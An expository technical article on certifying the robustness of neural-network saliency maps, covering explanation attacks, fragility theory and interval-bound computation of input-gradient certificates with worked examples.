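# Certifying the robustness of neural-network explanations through gradient-certified training

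## Saliency maps, attacks on them, and what a certificate adds

A neural-network classifier turns an input, such as a chest X-ray or the fields of a loan application, into a score for each possible label, but gives no reasons for the scores. Explanation methods try to supply reasons afterwards, often as a saliency map, which assigns each pixel or field a number according to how much it influenced the result. From 2017 onwards, researchers showed that these maps are fragile, because someone can alter an image too slightly for the eye to notice and get a very different map while the predicted label stays the same. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022) gives a way to compute a guaranteed limit on how much a map can change. Its training method, gradient-certified training, adds that limit to the loss that a network minimises while it learns. Both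 the limit and the training method concern the input gradient, a single vector.

### The input gradient as a saliency map

A feed-forward network passes its input x through a stack of layers. Layer k multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights W⁽ᵏ⁾, adds a vector of biases b⁽ᵏ⁾, and applies a simple non-linear function σ to each entry of the result:

ζ⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾z⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾,  z⁽ᵏ⁾ = σ(ζ⁽ᵏ⁾),  starting from z⁽⁰⁾ = x.

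The function σ is usually the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry of ζ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the pre-activation of one neuron. The forward pass computes the layers in order to produce the scores. A loss function L then measures how badly those scores fit the correct label.

The backward pass applies the chain rule in the other direction. It starts from the derivative of the loss with respect to the output and, layer by layer, multiplies by the derivative of σ and by the weights. For a ReLU that derivative is 1 where the pre-activation is positive and 0 where it is negative, so each neuron works as a switch that passes the signal back or blocks it. Training needs the backward pass for the derivatives with respect to the weights. Carried all the way down to the input, the same calculation yields v = ∇ₓL, one derivative for each input feature.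 That vector is the input gradient. (One can also start from the score of a class instead of the loss, and many explanation methods do.)

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) argued from the linear case that a saliency map can be read as an explanation. If a class score were wᵀx + b, the size of each entry of w would show how much the corresponding pixel counts. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any given image a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function whose weights are the derivatives of the score. Their map therefore shows the absolute value of each derivative (for a colour image, the largest across the colour channels) and takes one backward pass to compute. However, the approximation holds only in some neighbourhood of the image, and ordinary training does not control how small that neighbourhood is.

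Several later methods also start from the input gradient. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) averages the maps from many copies of an image, each with random noise added. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from a reference input to the actual one, then multiplies the result by the difference between the two inputs. This helps with features that matter a great deal overall but have a derivative near zero at the actual input.

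### Why the map can move while the prediction stays

A network with two input features and two hidden neurons is enough to show the problem. Let the score be

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂).

For positive inputs, this is the larger of the two features. At the point (1.01, 1.00), both neurons are on, the score is 1.01, and its gradient is (1, 0), so the map attributes the whole score to the first feature. At (1.00, 1.01), the first neuron is off and the score is still 1.01, but the gradient is (0, 1). Changing each feature by 0.01 has reversed the map without changing the score.

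Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) describe this geometrically in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*. All inputs with the same score form a surface in input space, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to it. An attacker who wants to keep the score unchanged moves along this surface, and the gradient turns as sharply as the surface bends. In the toy network, the "surface" is a line with a right-angled corner, and the two points lie on either side of the corner.

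Their theorem makes the link exact for networks that use softplus, a smooth stand-in for the ReLU with a sharpness parameter β. Under some conditions on the neighbourhood, for two nearby points p and p₀ on the same surface,

‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d(p, p₀) ≤ βC · d(p, p₀).

Here h is the gradient scaled to length one, λ_max is the largest curvature of the surface nearby, d is the distance measured along the surface, and C is a constant that depends on the weights. Two images can be almost identical pixel by pixel and still lie far apart along a strongly curved surface, in which case the bound allows a large change in the map. As β grows, softplus approaches the ReLU and the bound grows without limit. The theorem therefore explains the fragility and suggests computing the map with a smaller β, but it gives no finite bound for the ReLU network itself. Dombrowski and three co-authors later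 extended the theory to attacks that change the output a little, in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020).

*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) gave an earlier account based on the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the score. A small change δ to the input changes the gradient by roughly Hδ. For a linear model, H is zero and the map can't change. For a score g(wᵀx) with g non-linear, the relative change in every feature's importance is wᵀδ · g″/g′. An attacker who moves each feature by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight makes wᵀδ equal to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If w has a fixed Euclidean norm, that sum tends to grow with the number of features, so maps for high-dimensional inputs should be easier to change. Consistent with this, maps for the small CIFAR-10 images were more robust in the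 experiments than maps for the larger ImageNet images.

In that simple model, the step that changes the map most also changes the score most. In deeper networks these two directions differ, which makes it possible to attack the explanation alone. Ghorbani and colleagues also pointed out that the explanation method is still working correctly when the map jumps, since it gives the correct derivative at both inputs. The network's own sensitivity changes abruptly between them, which is a reason to look for a fix in how the network learns.

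### Attacks through the input and attacks through the weights

An explanation attack is a small change, chosen to alter the saliency map, either to the input or to the network's weights.

Ghorbani and colleagues attacked the input image. They limited the change to any single pixel to a budget ε, required the predicted label to stay the same, and searched step by step for the image whose saliency map differed most from the original's. One version of the attack reduced the importance of the pixels that had ranked highest, and another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible. They tested 512 ImageNet images. With a budget of 8 (presumably on the usual 0–255 scale), even randomly adding or subtracting 8 at every pixel changed the maps so much that, on average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The deliberate attacks changed the maps considerably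 more. Integrated Gradients was the hardest to fool of the three explanation methods they compared, but the attacks worked on it too.

Dombrowski and colleagues went further and chose the whole map in advance. Their attack minimises the squared distance between the current map and the desired one, plus a penalty for any change in the network's output. In one example, a picture of a dog ends up with the explanation of a picture of a cat. They ran the attack on 100 images for each of six explanation methods. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output vector was on the order of a thousandth. A ReLU network has zero second derivative almost everywhere, which leaves the search without a gradient to follow, so both groups replaced ReLU with softplus during the search. The finished images also worked on the original network.

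In a targeted attack, such as the cat-and-dog attack, the attacker chooses a map and succeeds if the altered input's map comes within some threshold of it. An untargeted attack succeeds if it moves the map further than some threshold from the original. A network can be safe against a particular target, such as a map that puts all the importance in one corner of the image, and still be vulnerable to untargeted attacks. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021) showed that models that classify text have this weakness too.

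In the second threat model, the attacker changes the network and leaves the inputs alone. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) imagines a developer whose income-prediction model relies on race and sex, and who would rather hide this from a regulator than fix it. The developer continues training the finished model with an added penalty on the unwanted explanation. On the Adult income dataset, this produced a model with essentially the same accuracy whose map no longer showed race and sex. On ImageNet, the manipulated networks lost around two percentage points of top-1 accuracy and one of top-5 accuracy, and the false maps appeared across the whole validation set, which the attack had not used. An attempt to swap the explanations for "elephant" and "fire truck" succeeded on one architecture (VGG19), partly on a second and hardly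 at all on a third.

Heo and colleagues tested whether retraining had changed which pixels one manipulated network relied on, or only its saliency map. They perturbed pixels in order of importance. Following the old map's ranking hurt the manipulated network about as much as it had hurt the original, while the pixels ranked highest in the new map mattered less than randomly chosen ones. The network therefore still relied on roughly the same pixels, and the new map was wrong.

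*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) argues that real data occupy only a thin sheet within the space of possible inputs. Training determines how the network behaves along the sheet, but not its slope in directions leading off it. Many explanation methods respond mainly to those directions, so an attacker can change the explanations freely.

Wicker and colleagues guard against much smaller weight changes. They let each weight W move by at most a fraction γ of its own size, for instance 2.5% in their tests on medical images, while the retraining of Heo and colleagues has no such cap. A guarantee over 2.5% changes therefore doesn't protect against a dishonest developer who is free to retrain the model, and Wicker and colleagues acknowledge that some network outside the guaranteed range will always have a corrupted input gradient.

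### From surviving attacks to a certificate

The early defences tried to make the known attacks fail by smoothing the explanation, penalising curvature during training, or training on attacked examples. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) still describe gradient-based maps as vulnerable to imperceptible changes, and estimate that training with explicit curvature control takes about four times as much computation as ordinary training.

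Testing a defence against attacks cannot prove it robust, because an attack may fail even when a successful one exists. Attack robustness, the share of test inputs on which a given attack fails, is therefore an optimistic figure that a cleverer attack can only lower. Wicker and colleagues cite a 2018 finding by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner that, for predictions, attackers who adapt to a heuristic defence tend to get past it. They see no reason to expect better for explanations.

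A certificate is a proof that a stated property holds for every point of a set, whatever the attack. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, give a clear way to think about it. Suppose we measure stability by how many of the top K pixels stay in the top K, and let R* be the lowest overlap that any permitted change can cause. Finding R* exactly is probably intractable for most modern networks. Any particular attack shows an overlap at or above R*, so it can only overstate the robustness, while a certificate is a number that we can compute and that is provably no higher than R*. The true value lies between the two. (Their own certificate, when computed from a finite number of random samples, holds only with a chosen probability such as 95%. The bounds of Wicker and colleagues carry no such proviso.)

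A certification method is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it certifies every true one. The method of Wicker and colleagues is sound but not complete, so a property it fails to certify may still be true. For example, they used standard training for a network on PneumoniaMNIST, a dataset of chest X-rays. The network resisted the attacks impressively, yet they could not certify its explanations. These results don't show whether a stronger attack would have succeeded or the computed bound was too loose to prove a true property.

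The bounds come from interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit. The sum of two intervals runs from the sum of their lower limits to the sum of their upper limits, so if a lies in [1, 2] and b in [−3, 1], then a + b lies in [−2, 3]. The product runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of the end points. Here those are −3, 1, −6 and 2, so ab lies in [−6, 2]. The method is sound because the result contains every value that can occur, even after a long chain of such steps. It is incomplete because it treats each occurrence of a variable as independent. For a in [1, 2], it puts a − a in [−1, 1], although the answer is always zero.

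If each feature in the earlier two-feature network can vary by up to ε = 0.02 around the point (1.01, 1.00), x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.03 and 0.05. The first neuron may be on or off, so its derivative can be 0 or 1, and the bound shows only that the derivative of the score with respect to each feature lies in [0, 1]. The bound therefore certifies nothing, as it should, because the reversal described earlier is possible within this budget. With ε = 0.004, x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.002 and 0.018. Both neurons stay on for every allowed input, so the gradient is always (1, 0) and no attack within that budget can change the map.

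## Stating the property to be certified

With ε = 0.004, the gradient of the two-feature network could not change at all. A certificate for a realistic network has to allow some changes to the map and rule out others. Which changes to allow depends on several choices made before any computation.

### Robust explanations and the reachable box

Wicker and colleagues begin with a set T of permitted inputs, normally the input interval [x − ε, x + ε]. The budget ε may differ between features, so a budget of zero for a loan applicant's age means that the attacker cannot alter it. For each feature i, let vᵢᴸ and vᵢᵁ be the smallest and largest values that the derivative ∂L/∂xᵢ takes anywhere in T. The explanation at x is δ-input-robust if

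vᵢᵁ − vᵢᴸ ≤ δᵢ for every feature i.

Here δ is a vector with one width per feature, and it measures the fragility of the explanation.

A second definition covers attacks on the weights. The input stays at x, and each weight W can lie anywhere in [W − γ|W|, W + γ|W|]. The explanation is δ-model-robust if the same inequality holds when the smallest and largest derivatives are taken over all these networks. The interval's width is proportional to |W|, so a weight of exactly zero cannot change, and the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who restores pruned connections.

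Both definitions lead to a box E of all vectors v′ with vᵢᴸ ≤ v′ᵢ ≤ vᵢᵁ for every i, which Wicker and colleagues call the reachable set of explanations. No attack within the budget can push the gradient outside E, but E may also contain gradients that no such attack can produce. In the two-feature network with ε = 0.02, the only possible gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The smallest box containing both is the unit square, which also includes (1, 1), a map that gives both features full credit.

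Later work doesn't always use δ in this sense. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, measure how far the gradient can move from its original value, ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x′)‖. For any one feature, the width is between one and two times this one-sided distance, so comparing δ values across papers is risky. *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* instead states gradient properties as linear constraints attached to particular inputs, which can express requirements such as "this derivative must not be negative".

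### Which function to differentiate

A classifier usually turns its class scores s_c into probabilities with the softmax function, p_c = exp(s_c) / Σₖ exp(sₖ). Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss −log p_y, where y is the correct label. The two definitions leave L open, so it can stand for this loss or for a single class score. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the relation between the two gradients, which one can rearrange as

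∇L = −Σₖ pₖ (∇s_y − ∇sₖ).

The score gradient ∇s_y shows which features raise the score of class y. The loss gradient shows which features favour y over its rivals, giving more weight to more probable rivals. These features lower the loss, so the loss gradient has a minus sign. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves a similar identity for Grad-CAM, which uses the gradients at an inner layer, and describes the choice between scores and probabilities as still debated.

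One argument for certifying the loss gradient rather than the score gradient comes from *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020). Adding any function g(x) to every class score leaves the probabilities, the loss and the loss gradient unchanged, but it shifts every score gradient by ∇g. Two networks can therefore make identical predictions on every input while one has a steady score gradient and the other an unsteady one. A certificate for the score gradient depends partly on g, which doesn't affect any prediction.

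The loss gradient also has a drawback, because it depends on the network's confidence. Suppose two classes have a linear score difference, s_y − s_other = wᵀx + b. Then ∇L = −(1 − p_y)w. If p_y rises from 0.90 to 0.99 within the input interval, the gradient shrinks tenfold although the relative importance of the features stays the same. So even a linear classifier can have a large δ when L is the loss, whereas its score gradients never change. A constant loss gradient means that the loss is linear over the interval, which is different from the class scores being linear.

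Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities over logits, except for methods whose gradients tend to vanish when the network is very confident. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that the performance of gradient-based methods fluctuated significantly between the two, and that current methods rarely distinguish clearly between them. A certificate should therefore come with a statement of which function it covers. Wicker and colleagues keep L flexible so that it can also represent explanations for classes other than the predicted one. Ghitu and colleagues differentiate the network's output.

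The property must also fix the label used in the loss. The true label is available on a test set but not after deployment, and if the network misclassifies an image, the gradient for the true label explains a class that the network did not predict. The predicted label avoids both problems, but it can change inside the input interval. In the two-class case, the loss gradient at the decision boundary is −½∇(s_a − s_b) for label a and +½∇(s_a − s_b) for label b, so every sign in the explanation flips when the prediction changes. A certificate computed for a fixed label doesn't rule this out without a proof that the prediction is the same throughout T.

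Many attacks must leave the predicted label unchanged, but Definition 1 of Wicker and colleagues has no such condition. Wang and Kong (2023), in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations*, set out the worst case both with and without it. The worst case without the condition is at least as large, so a certificate that omits it is stronger. But such a certificate may be the wrong thing to require near a decision boundary, where a good explanation ought to change. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, go further and argue that an explanation should vary wherever the network's behaviour does, even if the label stays the same. In their small example, some neighbours of an input shared its predicted class but had internal representations close to those of the other class.

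In one setting, Wang and Kong found that requiring the label to stay the same makes no difference. They limit the Euclidean length of the change to the input, assume that the explanation map varies linearly nearby, and consider only the second most likely label as a rival. The worst change and its opposite are then equally bad, and at least one of them preserves the label.

### From an interval to a verdict

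The next step is to decide whether any gradient in the box E would count as a successful attack. Wicker and colleagues mostly use the mean squared error h, the average over features of the squared difference between two maps, and compare it with a threshold τ.

To rule out a targeted attack, one finds the point of the box closest to the target map vᵗᵃʳᵍ and checks that even this point is further away than τ. The mean squared error is a sum with one term per feature, and the box lets each feature vary independently, so the closest point comes from clipping each target value to its interval:

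vᵢᶜᵉʳᵗ = vᵢᵗᵃʳᵍ if it lies in [vᵢᴸ, vᵢᵁ], and otherwise the nearer end of the interval.

If h(vᶜᵉʳᵗ, vᵗᵃʳᵍ) > τ, no attack within the budget can succeed.

For an untargeted attack, the dangerous point is the one furthest from the original gradient v, so each feature takes the more distant end of its interval:

vᵢᶜᵉʳᵗ = vᵢᴸ if |vᵢ − vᵢᴸ| > |vᵢ − vᵢᵁ|, and vᵢᵁ otherwise.

The certificate holds if h(v, vᶜᵉʳᵗ) < τ. (This is the form in Ghitu and colleagues. A misprint in the original paper gives vᵢᵁ in both cases.)

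Suppose the original gradient is (0.8, 0.1), the box is [0.6, 0.9] × [−0.2, 0.2] and the attacker wants the map (0, 1). Clipping the target to the box gives (0.6, 0.2), whose mean squared error from the target is (0.36 + 0.64)/2 = 0.5, so the network is safe from this attack for any τ below 0.5. For an untargeted attack, the furthest corner is (0.6, −0.2). Its mean squared error from the original gradient is (0.04 + 0.09)/2 = 0.065, so the certificate holds for any τ above 0.065.

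Both tests remain sound if E is larger than it needs to be, because a larger box can only bring the target closer and move the furthest corner further away. But this also means a true property can fail the test. In the two-feature network with ε = 0.02, every gradient has a mean squared error of at least 0.5 from the target (1, 1). Yet (1, 1) lies inside the box, so the targeted test fails for every τ. The limits on each derivative are already exact, so the slack comes from the shape of the box.

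Saliency maps often show absolute values, while E contains signed derivatives. An untargeted certificate for E also holds for the absolute map, because | |a| − |b| | ≤ |a − b| for any two numbers. For a targeted attack on the absolute map, one must convert the intervals to absolute values before clipping, so that [−0.2, 0.2] becomes [0, 0.2].

### Comparing directions with cosine similarity

The cosine similarity of two maps, cos(a, b) = aᵀb / (‖a‖‖b‖), ignores their lengths. It equals 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Wang and Kong prefer it because it reflects the relative importance of features. It also removes the confidence problem in the linear classifier above, where the loss gradient changes length but never direction.

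A higher cosine means greater similarity, so the inequalities now run the other way. A targeted attack succeeds if the cosine with the target reaches τ, and certifying against it requires an upper bound on that cosine over the whole box. An untargeted attack succeeds if the cosine with the original falls to τ or lower, which calls for a lower bound. (The appendix in which Wicker and colleagues discuss cosine similarity describes minimising it for targeted attacks, which is the wrong direction.)

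Finding the exact extreme is harder than before because the length ‖v′‖ depends on every feature. A simpler approach is to bound the numerator and the length separately. Let r_min and r_max be the smallest and largest lengths of any vector in the box. Choosing the value closest to zero in each interval gives r_min, and choosing the value furthest from zero gives r_max.

For a targeted attack, let N be the largest value of v′ᵀvᵗᵃʳᵍ over the box, which comes from choosing the better end of the interval for each feature. Then

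cos(v′, vᵗᵃʳᵍ) ≤ N / (r_min‖vᵗᵃʳᵍ‖) if N > 0, and ≤ N / (r_max‖vᵗᵃʳᵍ‖) if N ≤ 0.

For an untargeted attack, let n be the smallest value of v′ᵀv. Then

cos(v′, v) ≥ n / (r_max‖v‖) if n ≥ 0, and ≥ n / (r_min‖v‖) if n < 0.

If the box contains the zero vector, r_min is zero and any bound that divides by it is useless. This is reasonable, because a gradient that can shrink to zero can also grow again in almost any direction.

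In the numerical example, the targeted bound is 0.2/0.6 ≈ 0.33, close to the true maximum of 0.32. The untargeted bound is only 0.62, although the true minimum is 0.90, because n and r_max come from different corners of the box. A result in Wang and Kong does much better here. If every reachable gradient lies within Euclidean distance R of v, and R ≤ ‖v‖, then

cos(v′, v) ≥ √(1 − R²/‖v‖²).

Taking R as the distance to the furthest corner gives R² = 0.13 and ‖v‖² = 0.65, so the bound is √0.8 ≈ 0.89. Wang and Kong compute their R by assuming that the map varies linearly near the input, which would not give a strict certificate. But the inequality is purely geometric, so it also holds when R comes from a sound box.

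### Choosing the threshold and the scale

There is no theory for choosing τ. Wicker and colleagues set theirs by looking at maps and judging when an attack had visibly worked. Another option is to fix the permitted change and find the largest ε at which the certificate still holds. Wang and Kong also describe this version of the problem. It gives each input a certified radius, but someone still has to decide how much change is acceptable.

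An absolute threshold also depends on the scale of the gradient. Multiplying every class score by ten does not change the predicted labels, but it makes every score gradient and its δ ten times larger and the mean squared error a hundred times larger. Measuring pixels from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1 divides the gradient by 255. If the two-feature network's score were a thousand times smaller, the map could still reverse completely, but no δᵢ would exceed 0.001.

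Networks with small gradients therefore pass the untargeted test easily, but they can fail the targeted one. On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, Wicker and colleagues use targets with a five-by-five block of ones near a corner and zeros elsewhere, and set τ = 0.04. An all-zero map differs from such a target in 25 of 784 pixels, so its mean squared error is 25/784 ≈ 0.032, which is below τ. Taken literally, the criterion would count a network with a near-zero gradient as successfully attacked even if the image had not been changed.

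The usual remedy is to divide by the size of the original explanation. Agarwal and colleagues do this feature by feature, because different explanation methods produce values on very different scales. They divide the resulting relative change by the change in the input, the internal representation or the output scores, which gives three measures. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) still lists these among the main measures of stability. However, dividing feature by feature lets a pixel whose original importance was almost zero dominate the result. Dividing the length of the whole change by the length of the original gradient, ‖vᶜᵉʳᵗ − v‖ / ‖v‖, avoids this and cancels any common scaling of the scores.

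For values below 1 on this relative scale, the cosine bound above limits how far the map can turn. From 1 upwards, the distance alone no longer rules out a blank map, and at 2 it no longer rules out a map with every sign reversed. Wicker and colleagues use a threshold of 2.0 in their untargeted MNIST test. Their text applies it to the ratio of lengths ‖vᶜᵉʳᵗ‖ / ‖v‖, but the caption of the corresponding figure describes the average δ divided by the gradient's magnitude. The ratio of lengths is a poor measure of change because a completely reversed map has a ratio of 1 and would pass.

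Normalising by the original length doesn't remove the effect of confidence on the loss gradient. If p_y is 0.99 at the original input of the linear classifier and 0.90 elsewhere in the interval, the relative change is 9, although the ranking of features stays the same. Scaling both maps to length one removes this effect and is equivalent to using the cosine, because the squared distance between two unit vectors a and b is 2 − 2cos(a, b).

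For some purposes, only the ranking of features matters. In their tests on financial data, Wicker and colleagues count an attack as successful if it puts gender among the five features with the largest gradients. The box can rule this out without any τ if at least five other features have a smallest possible gradient magnitude above gender's largest. Other certificates bound rankings directly, including the overlap between the top K features before and after an attack. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) surveys several of them.

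## Computing bounds on the input gradient

The tests for targeted and untargeted attacks assume that the limits vᵢᴸ and vᵢᵁ are already known. Ghitu and colleagues note that a maximisation closely related to finding them exactly is NP-complete even for fully connected networks, so there is no known efficient method that always solves it. Wicker and colleagues instead compute limits that may be wider than necessary but never too narrow. They use interval bound propagation (IBP), which carries lower and upper limits through the network's operations by interval arithmetic. This gives the gradient interval, a box that contains the input gradient at every point of the input interval. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) call this kind of method "certification" because it is sound but not complete, and reserve "verification" for methods that are both.

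A small network makes the steps easy to follow. Let the score be

f(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.3) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂),

and let the input be x = (0.6, 0.2). The two pre-activations are 0.1 and 0.8, so both neurons are on. The gradient is 2·(1, −1) + (1, 1) = (3, −1), which means that the score rises with the first feature and falls with the second.

### Forward through the layers

It helps to describe an interval by its centre μ and its radius r, which is half its width. For an input interval, μ is the input itself and r is the budget ε. If the values entering a layer have centre μ and radius r, the pre-activations have

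centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. To raise one neuron's pre-activation as far as possible, an attacker moves every incoming value by its full radius in the direction of the sign of its weight, and the effects add up to one entry of |W|r. For a single layer with fixed weights, these limits are exact for each neuron.

In the example, both neurons have two incoming weights of size 1, so each pre-activation's interval has a radius of 2ε. With ε = 0.1, the first pre-activation lies in [−0.1, 0.3] and the second in [0.6, 1.0].

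The activation function σ is applied next. If σ never decreases, the smallest and largest inputs give the smallest and largest outputs, so it is enough to apply σ to the endpoints of each interval. For example, the ReLU turns [−0.1, 0.3] into [0, 0.3] and leaves [0.6, 1.0] unchanged. In a deeper network, these intervals become the input to the next layer. If the intervals entering a layer contain every value that can occur, so do the intervals leaving it. The final intervals therefore contain every possible value of the class scores.

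### The range of each derivative

The backward pass needs the derivative σ′ at every neuron, and the bounds from the forward pass determine which values it can take. For a ReLU neuron, σ′ is 1 if both pre-activation bounds are positive and 0 if both are negative. If the bounds have opposite signs, the neuron is unstable, and the method represents σ′ as the interval [0, 1]. With ε = 0.1, the first neuron in the example is unstable and the second stays active.

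Other activation functions need more care here, because σ can be monotonic while its derivative is not. The sigmoid always increases, but its derivative rises to 0.25 at zero and then falls. For a pre-activation in [−1, 2], the derivative is about 0.197 at one end and 0.105 at the other. An interval built from these two values would leave out the maximum of 0.25 and break the guarantee. Wicker and colleagues handle non-monotonic activation functions by cutting them at their turning points and comparing the values on each piece, and the same method works for σ′.

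The derivative of softplus, the smooth stand-in for the ReLU, always increases, so its values at the two ends of an input interval are its bounds. It also changes gradually. If softplus with β = 1 replaced both ReLUs in the example, the gradient interval at ε = 0.1 would be about 0.28 wide for each feature. The next steps show that the width is 2 for the ReLU network. But the narrower interval applies only to the softplus network, so an attacker could still change the ReLU network's map.

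### Backward to the input

Let d⁽ᵏ⁾ be the derivative of the score with respect to the pre-activations of layer k, and suppose that the last layer K has no activation, so that its pre-activations are the class scores. The backward pass starts with a 1 for the chosen class and a 0 for every other. Ghitu and colleagues write out the step from one layer to the one before:

d⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ = (W⁽ᵏ⁾)ᵀ d⁽ᵏ⁾ ⊙ σ′(ζ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾).

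The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and ᵀ swaps the rows and columns of the weight matrix, so that signals travel from a layer's outputs back to its inputs. The input has no activation, so the last step has no factor σ′, and the input gradient is v = (W⁽¹⁾)ᵀ d⁽¹⁾.

The interval version replaces each quantity with its limits. Multiplying by the fixed matrix (W⁽ᵏ⁾)ᵀ works as in the forward pass, with absolute weights for the radius. The entry-by-entry product needs the four products of the end points. If a signal lies in [gᴸ, gᵁ] and the derivative in [sᴸ, sᵁ], then

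lower limit = min(gᴸsᴸ, gᴸsᵁ, gᵁsᴸ, gᵁsᵁ),
upper limit = max(gᴸsᴸ, gᴸsᵁ, gᵁsᴸ, gᵁsᵁ).

The 2022 preprint by Wicker and colleagues swaps the limits, giving the maximum as the lower limit and the minimum as the upper. It also mistakenly lists a product of the two ends of the same interval. The rule is simple for ReLU networks. A neuron that stays on passes the signal's interval back unchanged, one that stays off passes back zero, and an unstable one, which could be on or off, extends the interval just far enough to include zero.

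In the example, the backward pass brings the signal 2 to the first neuron and 1 to the second. With ε = 0.1, the unstable first neuron turns 2 into [0, 2]. The derivative for the first feature is then [0, 2] + 1 = [1, 3], and for the second, where the first neuron has weight −1, it is −[0, 2] + 1 = [−1, 1]. A smaller budget gives a very different result:

| Quantity | ε = 0.04 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
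| First pre-activation | [0.02, 0.18] | [−0.1, 0.3] |
| Second pre-activation | [0.72, 0.88] | [0.6, 1.0] |
| σ′ at the first neuron | 1 | [0, 1] |
| σ′ at the second neuron | 1 | 1 |
| Derivative for x₁ | 3 | [1, 3] |
| Derivative for x₂ | −1 | [−1, 1] |
| Fragility δ | (0, 0) | (2, 2) |

The first neuron stays on as long as 2ε is below 0.1, so δ is zero for every budget ε below 0.05 and jumps to (2, 2) just above that. In larger ReLU networks, the gradient interval of a class score also widens in jumps as more neurons become unstable.

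For the untargeted test at ε = 0.1, the corner of the box furthest from the original gradient (3, −1) is (1, 1), and the mean squared error is (2² + 2²)/2 = 4. The certificate therefore holds for any threshold τ above 4. This is a large change for a gradient of length 3.16, since the map turns by about 63 degrees and the second feature changes sign. The bound is attained at the input (0.5, 0.3), where the first neuron is off and the gradient is (1, 1).

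### Starting from the loss

If the explanation is the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, the backward pass starts from the derivative of the loss with respect to each class score. This derivative is p_y − 1 for the label y and p_c for any other class c, where p_c is the predicted probability of class c. These starting values now depend on the input, so they are intervals too. Since p_c rises with its own score s_c and falls as the other scores rise, its lower limit uses the lower limit of s_c and the upper limits of the other scores. Its upper limit uses the upper limit of s_c and the lower limits of the others. *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) also starts an interval backward pass from the cross-entropy gradient.

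Starting from the loss gradient can widen the bounds for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Suppose there are two classes and p_y lies between 0.90 and 0.99. The starting intervals are [−0.1, −0.01] for the label and [0.01, 0.1] for the other class. The two values always sum to zero, but interval arithmetic treats them as independent. If a feature has weight 1 in both class scores of a linear classifier, it does not affect the probabilities, so its true loss gradient is zero. The computed interval is [−0.09, 0.09], and it would be a hundred times wider if both weights were 100.

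The identity ∇L = −Σₖ pₖ(∇s_y − ∇sₖ) from the previous section suggests a way to avoid this. Subtracting each rival class's last-layer weights from the label's before any interval arithmetic cancels whatever the scores have in common. The interval for this feature then shrinks to zero.

### When the weights vary as well

So far, one factor in every matrix product has been fixed. An attack on the weights makes both factors uncertain, because from the second layer on, uncertain weights multiply uncertain values. Wicker and colleagues handle this with a result that they call Lemma 1. Let A be any matrix between Aᴸ and Aᵁ, let B be any matrix between Bᴸ and Bᵁ, and write A_μ, B_μ for the centres and A_r, B_r for the radii. Then every entry of AB lies within

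A_μB_μ ± (|A_μ|B_r + A_r|B_μ| + A_rB_r).

To see why this is sound, write A = A_μ + P and B = B_μ + Q, where no entry of P or Q is larger in size than the corresponding radius. Multiplying out gives

AB = A_μB_μ + A_μQ + PB_μ + PQ.

The first term is the centre, and each of the other three is bounded in magnitude by the corresponding term of the radius.

An appendix to the paper describes the lemma as exact except when one interval is centred at zero and the other is not. The product [1, 3] × [1, 3] is a counterexample. Its true range is [1, 9], but both centres are 2 and both radii are 1, so the lemma gives 4 ± (2 + 2 + 1), or [−1, 9]. The upper limit is right, since P = Q = 1 makes all three terms positive. The lower limit would require all three terms to be negative at once, but when P and Q are both −1, their product is +1 and the third term is positive.

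The lemma is exact for [−1, 1] × [1, 3], the case that the appendix singles out as loose. It gives [−3, 3], which is the true range. For the product of two numbers, the lemma is exact whenever either interval is centred at zero or has zero width, and too wide at one end otherwise. The lower limit of −1 allows a negative product although every possible product is positive, and this kind of sign error can make a neuron look unstable.

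The lemma is the matrix form of an interval multiplication rule whose overestimation has a known limit. In *Fast and Parallel Interval Arithmetic*, Rump (1999) proved that the computed radius is never more than 1.5 times the true one, and that the same factor holds for every entry of a matrix product. The product [0, 2] × [0, 2] reaches this limit, since the computed interval is [−2, 4] and the true one is [0, 4].

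For narrower intervals Rump has a sharper result. Let e be the radius of one interval divided by the size of its centre, and f the same ratio for the other, with either counting as 1 if the interval contains zero. The factor is then at most

1 + ef/(e + f).

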